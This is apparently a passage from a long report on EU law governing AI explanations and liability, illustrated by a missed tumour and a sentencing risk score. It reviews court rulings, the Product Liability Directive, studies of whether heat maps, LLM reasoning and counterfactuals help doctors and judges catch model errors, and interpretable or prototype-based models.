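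The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no useful remedy, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from a Dutch research programme, describes the test as whether the automated part plays a "determining role".

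Wisconsin's judges struggled with much the same question when they tried to separate considering a score from relying on it, and they had only the trial judge's word for how much COMPAS had influenced him. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had better evidence, because it found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. A pattern across many decisions is harder to dismiss than one judge's stated reasons, but it can also help the institution. The median judge in Kentucky rejected the state's bail recommendation about two-thirds of the time, so it would be difficult to show that judges there drew strongly on it.

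In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court explained what information people can demand about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe, in a form the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, though it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

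Such an answer would have been useful to Loomis. The vendor could have told him, for instance, that with six earlier arrests instead of twelve his score would have dropped from 8 to 5. It is much less useful for a scan, because the inputs are millions of pixels and no patient could make sense of a slightly darker pixel. A company that doesn't know which features of the data produced a result may be unable to comply.

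Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a rule that always favours the company. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, by contrast, upheld the use of a formula that neither it nor Loomis had seen.

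Neither ruling clearly helps the two people in the invented cases. Criminal courts handle personal data under a separate law, Directive 2016/680. It also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not mention the logic involved. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already do so, so it matters more to the man in prison than to a loan applicant. According to AlgoSoc's commentary, it can fill gaps left by the GDPR, which does not cover most partly automated decisions or any that use no personal data. Article 86 can apply whether the AI only advised on the result or fully determined it.

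The woman would struggle to claim an explanation under the GDPR because a radiologist read her scan, so the decision was not solely automated. She would have a strong claim if the hospital had let the AI file clear scans without anyone looking at them. In that case the hospital would also have needed her explicit consent or a specific legal basis, because the decision used health data. If the radiologist almost always accepted the AI's answer, the woman could try to use the SCHUFA ruling, but she would need the hospital's records to prove that pattern.

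### Software as a product

Software delivered without hardware appears not to count as a product under the old English statute that Lawton and colleagues described. The new EU directive, by contrast, covers stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise from updates or further learning while the product is under their control.

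The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says that the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the hospital's detector was on the market before then, the woman will probably have to sue under the 1985 rules. Each member state must also pass its own law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. States are often late, and until they pass the law, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

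Chambers' *Defective by design* explains that a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Few people sued under the old rules. Wei and colleagues cite 547 litigated cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, or little more than one a year in each state. They attribute the low number partly to the cost of suing, which rises with the complexity of the technology.

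Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) should lower that cost. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form where that is proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, but secrecy does not by itself defeat the request. Judges also have to make certain presumptions in the claimant's favour, which the manufacturer can try to rebut:

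- The product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- It was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- It was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- A proven defect caused the damage if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

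The last presumption was written with products like neural networks in mind. How much it helps claimants depends on the country. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so a standard of "likely" makes a claim significantly easier to prove there. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption may help an Irish claimant very little.

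The presumption about safety rules connects the directive to the AI Act. From August 2028, a patient who shows that the instructions left out a known weakness could argue that the detector broke Article 13 and was therefore defective. Until then, she can use breaches of the medical device rules in the same way.

### Is a missed tumour a defect?

Wei and colleagues doubt that a patient would get this far. Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A scanner that burns a patient is plainly unsafe, but an algorithm that misses a tumour may only have performed poorly. Its maker could argue that it did not harm the patient, who already had the tumour.

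Article 7 of the directive requires judges assessing a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A smoke alarm that fails to sound in a fire injures nobody directly, but most people would call it unsafe. A tumour detector is similar, at least if its maker sold it to prevent missed cancers and not just to save radiologists time.

Every detector misses some tumours, and nobody is entitled to expect a perfect one. Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. A single missed tumour therefore proves little, so the woman needs to know how often the detector misses tumours like hers.

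Suppose that, according to its instructions, the software finds 95% of tumours of that size. The court orders disclosure, and an expert discovers that the software found only 160 of 200 such tumours at hospitals like hers. It missed 40, when at the stated rate it would have missed 10. If those 10 would have been missed in any case, the other 30 are due to the shortfall, so there is a 75% chance (30 in 40) that her tumour was one of them. A defect and a causal link therefore both look likely, without anyone having to explain how the network processed her scan.

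If the detector had missed only 10 tumours, missing the woman's would probably not have proved a defect. The objection from Wei and colleagues is strongest in this case, because the product would have worked as advertised and hers would have been one of the few tumours it missed. A cautious manufacturer could also claim to find only 80% of tumours. The same 40 misses would then match its claim, though hospitals might prefer a competitor's product.

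### Who explains, who proves and who pays

| | Missed tumour | Risk score at sentencing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must explain | Nobody under the AI Act, though a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence | The court, if Article 86 applies |
| Who must prove what | The patient must prove a defect, damage and causation against the manufacturer, or carelessness against the hospital | The man must show on appeal that the sentence was unlawful or unfair |
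| Who pays | The manufacturer if the product was defective, the hospital if its staff were careless | Usually nobody |

Under the directive, another person's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the woman, so she can claim her full loss from it if the detector was defective, even if the radiologist was careless too. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital. It cannot use a contract to escape her claim, so a licence like HeartWise's, which left final decisions to the clinic, would not protect it. An indemnity clause might still require the hospital to reimburse the manufacturer.

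She also has to show that the delay mattered. Suppose prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of survival and the delay reduced it to 10%. A court that requires proof that she would probably have survived with a prompt diagnosis may award her nothing, because her chance would have been only 40%. Wei and colleagues report that France and Italy, among others, compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. If full damages were €500,000, a court using that approach could award 30% of them, or €150,000.

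The man's position is worse, even if he can prove that the risk tool was faulty. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not two years in prison. European legal systems generally make it hard to sue a judge personally, and where the state can be liable for a judicial error, the error usually has to be grave. He can ask a higher court to shorten the sentence, and an explanation under Article 86 might give him grounds for the appeal.

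In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. Under it, courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs claims against careless hospitals. The proposal would probably not have helped either person in these cases, since its preamble excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given advice. That exclusion rested on the idea that such harm is easy to trace to the human, which is doubtful when an opaque model has influenced a radiologist.

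### Does oversight return the blame to the human?

The AI Act may give lawyers a new argument against the radiologist. Article 14 requires that she be able to disregard or override the system in any situation. If she could have rejected the AI's answer but did not, the hospital or the manufacturer can argue that the mistake was hers. On this view, the Act creates the liability sinks that Lawton and colleagues warned about, because it guarantees that a human with formal control is always present. A specialist quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

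The AI Act's provision on automation bias does little to protect a radiologist. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for this bias unevenly between makers and deployers, and question whether making people aware of it is enough. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's warnings about COMPAS had the same weakness. A radiologist can know that people trust machines too readily and still be unable to tell whether she is doing so with a particular scan. If she misses a tumour, a lawyer could use her training on automation bias to argue that she should have known better.

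The 2026 amendments also weakened employers' duty on staff AI literacy. The Act originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of it. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 26 of the AI Act provides a good reply to the objection, however, because it makes the hospital responsible for organising oversight and requires that the people assigned to it have real competence, authority and support. If the hospital gave the radiologist 30 seconds for each scan, she could argue that nobody can check an AI's work in that time and that the hospital had failed in its own duty. National courts will decide how much weight to give this argument in a negligence case, but without the Act she could have relied only on general employment and safety law. The Product Liability Directive also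 helps her, since a patient with a workable claim against the manufacturer has less reason to make the doctor the main target.

How well this works will depend on evidence of the conditions in which people oversaw the AI. Article 26 sets no minimum time for reviewing an output. The system's logs may show when the AI delivered its result, and the hospital's records may show when the radiologist signed her report. If the hospital has deleted the logs after six months, she will find it much harder to prove that she didn't have time to disagree.

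## Whether explanations help doctors and judges catch a model's errors

Having time to disagree with an AI helps a radiologist only if she can tell when it is wrong. Regulators hope that explanations will help her tell. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. For opaque models, this usually means a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output.

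People want explanations to help the doctor or judge catch a model's error before acting on it, to justify the decision to the patient or defendant, and to settle who was to blame once something has gone wrong. Researchers have mostly tested whether explanations help people catch errors, and the results are discouraging.

### What a heat map shows

Suppose a neural network gives a chest X-ray an 80% chance of showing pneumonia. To make one common kind of heat map, software calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel would change that figure, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. Results for single pixels are noisy, so SmoothGrad repeats the calculation on many speckled copies of the image and averages the maps. Grad-CAM marks broader regions by using the network's later layers, which combine pixels into larger patterns.

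A doctor can see from the map which part of the image affected the output most. If the bright area covers a label in the corner of the film, she has good reason to distrust the result. But she can't see what about the area mattered. A bright patch over the lower lung could mean that the model responded to fluid there or to a wire crossing the same spot.

A heat map may also look sensible but misrepresent what caused the model's output. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation tools, includes measures of a map's fidelity, or how accurately it shows those causes. Software can calculate these measures, but only studies with medical professionals can establish whether a map is useful to them.

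### Biased advice, with and without heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large study of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to work online through nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. On the first two cases, which they assessed without AI, 73% of their judgements were correct. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with a heat map for each, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

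Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the team had trained to be biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps should have exposed the bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the maps focused entirely on areas of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. For the patients in that age group, they highlighted low bone density.

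| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the extra mistakes were diagnoses of illnesses the patients did not have. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall while arguing that explanations can be counterproductive, but the fall was larger without them. The experiment is evidence that heat maps did not help with biased advice, but it does not show that they did harm.

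If these figures held in practice, a hospital without heat maps would lose accuracy overall once more than about a fifth of predictions were biased (2.9 / 14.2). With heat maps, the threshold would be about a third (4.4 / 13.5), though the difference might be due to chance.

Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the biased models were looking in the wrong place. But a clinician who sees the ribs highlighted has to work out that the model is reacting to thin bones, which are a sign of age, and is therefore predicting pneumonia from the patient's age. Even then, she might not dismiss the prediction, because older people get pneumonia more often. The clinicians in the study were also younger than average, and specialists who read X-rays all day might have done better.

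### Higher accuracy without better error-catching

Several later studies found that doctors did better when AI advice came with explanations. This need not contradict the Michigan result, because average accuracy can rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, and a doctor gets a case right whenever she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. Without explanations, she follows 80% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, so she gets 68 + 10.5 = 78.5 cases right. If explanations make her more trusting, and those figures rise to 90% and 40%, she gets 76.5 + 9 = 85.5 right, seven more than before, even though she accepts more of the AI's mistakes. If the AI were right in only 40 of 100 cases, the same extra trust would lower her score from 74 to 72.

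A trial with a language model partly fits this pattern. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who read the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those given a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

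Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't show this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain diagnosis. Asking for reasoning had also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. They still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers compared only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong.

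The list of five diagnoses did worst. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list of options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others.

Doctors who give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI are probably not always deferring to it, because doctors make the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who could not see the suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant.

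*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by recording each doctor's answer before showing the AI's. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with the doctors correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

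In 48 of the decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A citation can be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer, and doctors did not reliably notice when one didn't. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already doubted her answer may have been more willing both to see support in a citation and to change her mind.

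Surveys of whether users like explanations give much more favorable results than tests of whether explanations help them catch errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people assessed claims with an AI's help. They rated having explanations as more helpful than having none, but relied on wrong advice just as much when it was explained.

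However, one of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review also lists that study among three in which clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much or used it to confirm what they already thought. Experience also seems to help. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. The same paper concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them distinguish good advice from bad.

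Heat maps may add little even when the AI is accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. It rose to 88.5% with the map, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

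### How to make a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Write *x* for the facts about a defendant, *f* for the tool and *f*(*x*) for its recommendation. The software looks for the altered set of facts *x′* that

minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*,

where *y′* is a different recommendation and *d* measures how far the altered facts are from the real ones.

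A hypothetical bail tool gives two points for a pending charge and one for each missed court date. It recommends release without conditions for scores up to three, and supervision for scores of four or more. A defendant with a pending charge and two missed dates scores four. He would have scored three with one fewer missed date, or two without the pending charge, so in either case the tool would have recommended release without conditions.

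A judge can see from these two counterfactuals which facts the recommendation depends on and how close it was to going the other way. They don't give her the whole formula or any evidence that it predicts anything. Someone also has to choose *d*, because there is no mathematical way to decide whether one missed court date is a smaller change than two years of age.

For a scan, the counterfactual is an altered picture. Software might clear a cloudy patch from a lung until the model no longer diagnoses pneumonia. The imaging review describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted such pictures more than two other kinds of explanation. That result describes users' impressions of the explanations, and trust helps only when the model is right.

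### Eight judges and a bail score

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested counterfactual explanations with eight sitting state judges. The judges had served for 16 years on average, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. In Zoom interviews of about an hour, they thought aloud while making decisions about invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa.

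The assessment uses only nine factors, so the researchers could check every combination. They kept as counterfactuals those that differed from the defendant's by a single change and led to a different recommendation. Each judge first decided using the ordinary report, then saw the counterfactuals and could revise the decision.

At first the judges mistook the counterfactuals for new facts. One saw a version with one missed court date instead of two and thought the defendant's record had changed. Others were confused about how the same man could have both a lighter and a heavier record. In a real court, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone over a conviction he does not have. Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them. The paper's title comes from one judge's answer.

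The first four judges had received only a short tutorial. The other four also received a live presentation on what counterfactuals are and how to use them. A judge who thought a defendant's age unimportant, for example, could see whether a slightly different age would have changed the recommendation, and adjust for it. Nearly all of these judges could explain the idea correctly, but the training did not change their decisions either.

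Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is part of the reason. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they do not ask what they would have decided about a defendant with a different past. They took the counterfactuals as that second question, though the researchers had meant them as information about the tool.

One judge did see a use for counterfactuals. If a single small change moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask questions. The judge might also use counterfactuals to decide which parts of a defendant's history to ask about at a hearing. A counterfactual might have helped another judge, who objected that the tool had given a young man with no record a score of 2 for new criminal activity instead of the minimum. The likely reason was his age, since younger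 defendants are more often rearrested. Seeing the score for an older but otherwise identical defendant might have made this clear.

The study showed one design to eight judges in two states, so it cannot show how judges in general would respond, though it is striking that all eight reacted alike. The judges were also deciding invented cases, and people describe their own reasoning poorly. More importantly for catching errors, the researchers did not plant any mistakes in the tool's recommendations, so a judge who learned how sensitive the tool was and left her decision unchanged may have been right.

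### Interpretable models or proven accuracy

If explanations do so little to catch errors, hospitals and courts could stop using models that need them. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models from the start. A post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and previous offences about as accurately as COMPAS did in the Florida data.

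Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, take the same position on medicine. They describe a model that predicted tumour volume from groups of related genes. It was at least as accurate as less transparent methods, used far fewer measurements, and let biologists see which groups mattered. But they concede that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data, and scans are among the most complex medical data.

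Alex London, the philosopher who compared opaque models to drugs whose mechanism is unclear, thinks medicine should put accuracy first. Convincing theories of disease have led doctors to treatments that later proved useless or harmful in trials. He thinks a hospital should require proof that a model performs well at a defined task, and should not accept a less accurate model because it comes with an explanation.

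The Michigan experiment supports Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but does not test her remedy, which is to use interpretable models instead. A scoring rule that added points for being over 80 would have revealed the bias to anyone who read it, but a clinician on a busy ward may not read it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a small test of whether clinicians diagnose better with a system built to be interpretable. Eight clinicians averaged 72.5% with it and 62.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The five senior clinicians improved, while the three junior ones got worse. Judges can misunderstand an interpretable model too. The Public Safety Assessment is one, and the bail judge who misunderstood the young man's score was used to working with it.

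The case for interpretability is stronger before doctors start using a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. People who examined the model found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The correlation was real, but it would mislead doctors in a hospital where priests visited at other times. A developer who finds such a rule can remove it, and has far more time to look than a clinician with a patient waiting. Post-hoc explanations can also help developers find such rules. Researchers have used heat maps and artificially altered images to look for shortcuts in models that detected COVID-19 on chest scans.

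Research on clinicians supports London's position. In the Michigan experiment, the accurate model helped clinicians even without heat maps, and the biased models made them less accurate with or without heat maps. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* likewise found that the usefulness of AI advice depended most consistently on whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI.

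But an overall accuracy figure would not have revealed the Michigan bias. Suppose a model is right for 97% of 900 younger patients but only 60% of 100 patients over 80. Its overall accuracy would still be 93%, so a trial would have to report results by age to reveal the problem. The trial would also have to be repeated, because a drug stays the same after its trial, but a model's maker may update it and another hospital may use it on different patients. If trials met both conditions, London's approach would protect older patients better than a heat map did.

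Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) object in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that most tools give doctors a ready-made conclusion and then an explanation to justify it. A tool that uses measurements from a single moment may give the same prediction for a patient who is recovering and one who is getting worse, if those measurements happen to coincide. Sokol and colleagues would rather help doctors follow how each patient is changing. This would leave more of the reasoning to the doctor, as would Lawton and colleagues' proposal to show the likely results of each treatment without recommending one. The approach still needs testing, since doctors can misread a trend as well as a recommendation.

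### Why a judge needs more than accuracy

London's argument is much weaker in a courtroom. The tools used there are only moderately accurate, and the kind of proof a drug trial provides is hard to get because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended. Unlike a patient, who takes an unexplained drug for her own benefit and can refuse it, a defendant faces jail to protect other people and cannot refuse.

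A judge must also give the defendant reasons, and the tool's good record with other people doesn't give the defendant anything to dispute in his own case. Like Loomis, he can't challenge how much an old arrest counted toward his score unless someone tells him. European law may entitle him to some explanation, but he can get a faithful account of the score only if the court or the vendor is able to give one.

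Rudin's remedy suits courts better for this reason, even if interpretable models turn out not to help judges catch errors. It would also require little change, since most court tools are already simple. But a judge may understand a rule and still think it a bad reason for a decision. Rudin's list predicts that any man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested again. A judge could fully explain this rule to a 19-year-old man, who could fairly object that he can't control his age or sex.

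Doctors have some of the same difficulty justifying a decision. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), physicians found AI-generated arguments for a diagnosis reasonably plausible and easy to understand, but were reluctant to use them to explain their decisions to colleagues. The arguments were not specific enough to the case and came with no information about their reliability. A doctor can often do without such an argument because she can order a biopsy and show the patient the result, but a judge has no comparable test for whether someone will reoffend.

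### Explanations as evidence after an injury

An explanation that did not help a clinician catch an error can still be used against her later. If a hospital stores the heat map with the X-ray, a patient's lawyer can point out that the map highlighted the ribs and ask why she followed advice that plainly had nothing to do with the lungs. The Michigan experiment would help her argue that she met the standard of care, because clinicians who saw such maps did little better than those who saw none.

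The experiment is also a problem for the rule that Wei and colleagues proposed, under which a doctor would be fully liable for agreeing with wrong AI advice that came with an explanation. Their formula assumes that a diligent doctor catches more errors as explanations improve. They envision explanations much fuller than a heat map, but the trial with GPT-4's written reasoning did not show that doctors rejected more wrong advice either. Unless explanations help doctors catch errors, the rule would increase doctors' liability without giving them more control, making them liability sinks.

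An expert witness can learn more from the same methods. She has weeks to study one scan and already knows that the diagnosis was wrong. She can test a counterfactual by altering the bone density in the image and running the model again. If the pneumonia score drops for this patient and for other elderly patients, the patient has evidence that the model was relying on age, and the maker has to explain why its testing missed this. But the expert can run the test only if the hospital has kept the original scan and the maker has kept the version of the model that analyzed it.

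## Comparing neural networks with human experts

Few doctors or judges have weeks to run tests on a model's output. They have to decide how far to trust a model without seeing how it works, as they already do with people. An experienced radiologist may sense that a scan looks wrong before she can say why, and her hospital relies on her anyway. Researchers have therefore tried to understand deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, by comparing them with expert intuition, knowledge that experts cannot put into words, and reasoning from similar past cases.

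### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the psychology of decision-making, held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue brings back information stored in memory, which supplies the answer. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts his definition and gives the example of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests turned positive. A nurse recognises a sick baby much as a child recognises a dog, and neither can list the features that led to the answer.

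The computer scientist Falchi, writing in the magazine *ERCIM News*, thinks the same is true of deep networks. If he is right, looking inside a network for its reasons is about as unlikely to work as asking the child for them. A hospital should instead ask what examples the network learned from and how often it has been right on the task. The answers would show how reliable the network is in general, but not why it gave a particular output.

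### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes. They expected to disagree, but concluded together that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, even if the expert cannot name them.
- The expert has had long practice in that environment, with quick and clear feedback.

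An expert's confidence doesn't show that a judgment is right, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected those patients and made his hunches appear correct.

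Radiology meets the first condition fairly well, because tumours usually change how tissue looks on a scan. But radiologists get uneven feedback on their judgments. If a radiologist reports a suspicious mass, a biopsy soon shows whether she was right. If she calls a scan clear, she may hear nothing more, even if a tumour she missed is found a year later at another hospital.

A model trained on a radiologist's reports would learn her mistakes along with her skill. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a tumour and the reports mention only 15 of them. A model that reproduced the reports perfectly would score 100% against them and miss a quarter of the tumours. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by waiting two years and labelling the scans with the patients' later diagnoses. Slow feedback is a smaller problem for a model than for a person, because software can match an old scan with its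 outcome long after the radiologist has forgotten it.

Bail decisions meet both conditions much less well. Court tools predict rearrest only moderately well, and judges never learn whether a particular detention was necessary. Collins's *Expertise* makes a similar point about parole, where judges get no rapid feedback on the results of their decisions. Even long experience of setting bail may therefore not give a judge trustworthy intuition.

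Waiting for more data does not help a model trained on bail records, because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants on gun charges, judges release 20, mainly people whose relatives came to court to vouch for them, and 2 of the 20 are rearrested. Of the 80 who stay in jail, 32 would have been rearrested if released. The rearrest rate would therefore be 34% if everyone were released, but a model trained only on the charge and the results for released defendants would estimate 10%.

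Even so, a model can outperform people where their intuition is poor. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which statistical methods were more accurate than clinicians in 63, less accurate in 8, and no different in the rest. They attribute much of the advantage to consistency, because people given the same facts twice often reach different conclusions. In one experiment, a researcher fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, and the formulas were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians themselves.

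Falchi suggests that we can also use the two conditions to decide when to trust a deep network. They are a good guide to whether the training data are adequate, but too strict as a test of whether a model is better than the person it advises. The bail tool that Angelova and colleagues studied beat 90% of the judges who overrode it, even though nobody could have developed reliable intuition in that environment.

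### Knowledge without stated rules

Saying that a neural network recognises cancer does not specify what it has learned to detect. Two networks might flag the same scans as cancerous, one because of the shape of a mass and the other because of a label printed by the cancer clinic. Both networks' results would fit the rule a radiologist would give, but only the first network's would still fit it at a hospital that printed different labels.

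In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described a kind of knowledge that falls between merely conforming to a rule and having it written down inside the system. He called it tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out his three requirements:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do.
- **Causal systematicity:** a single mechanism inside the system produces all the outputs that follow from the same rule, so the system has not just memorised each case separately.
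- **Syntactic structure:** inputs with the same meaning share a property that sets off that mechanism.

Davies thought neural networks failed the last requirement. The activity that represents "coffee" in a network differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared property to trigger a shared mechanism. Budding replies that language models represent words of similar meaning by similar sets of numbers, and that this is enough for the model to process them similarly. Her main evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited one stored fact and the model's answers to reworded questions changed too. She calls this evidence preliminary, because the model was an early one and later researchers found that editing other parts of a model worked about as well.

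If a network had tacit knowledge of a medical rule, users could expect it to apply the rule to new patients, and an engineer might correct a faulty rule in one place. But researchers need access to the network's internals to establish that it has this knowledge, and a doctor or judge has to rely on their findings.

### Reasoning from similar cases

Doctors and judges also justify decisions by pointing to earlier cases, and engineers can build this form of reasoning into a network. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu et al., 2017) presents a network that classifies an image by its similarity to a small set of learned examples, or prototypes. Rudin, who advocates interpretable models, co-wrote the paper.

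The network first compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers, *f*(*x*). Each prototype *p* is a list of the same length, and the network calculates the squared distance between the two:

*d* = ‖*f*(*x*) − *p*‖².

The network then uses learned weights to combine the distances into a probability for each class. In the simplest version, with one prototype per class, it picks the class whose prototype is nearest. Training also pulls every prototype close to at least one real example, so that the network can turn the prototypes back into recognisable pictures.

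This network classified 99.22% of handwritten digits correctly, almost the same as similar networks without prototypes. On pictures of cars seen from different angles, it scored 93.5%, compared with 94.2% without prototypes. If it classified a digit as a 6, a user could see which prototype 6 was closest. This explanation is faithful because the network uses those distances to classify the image.

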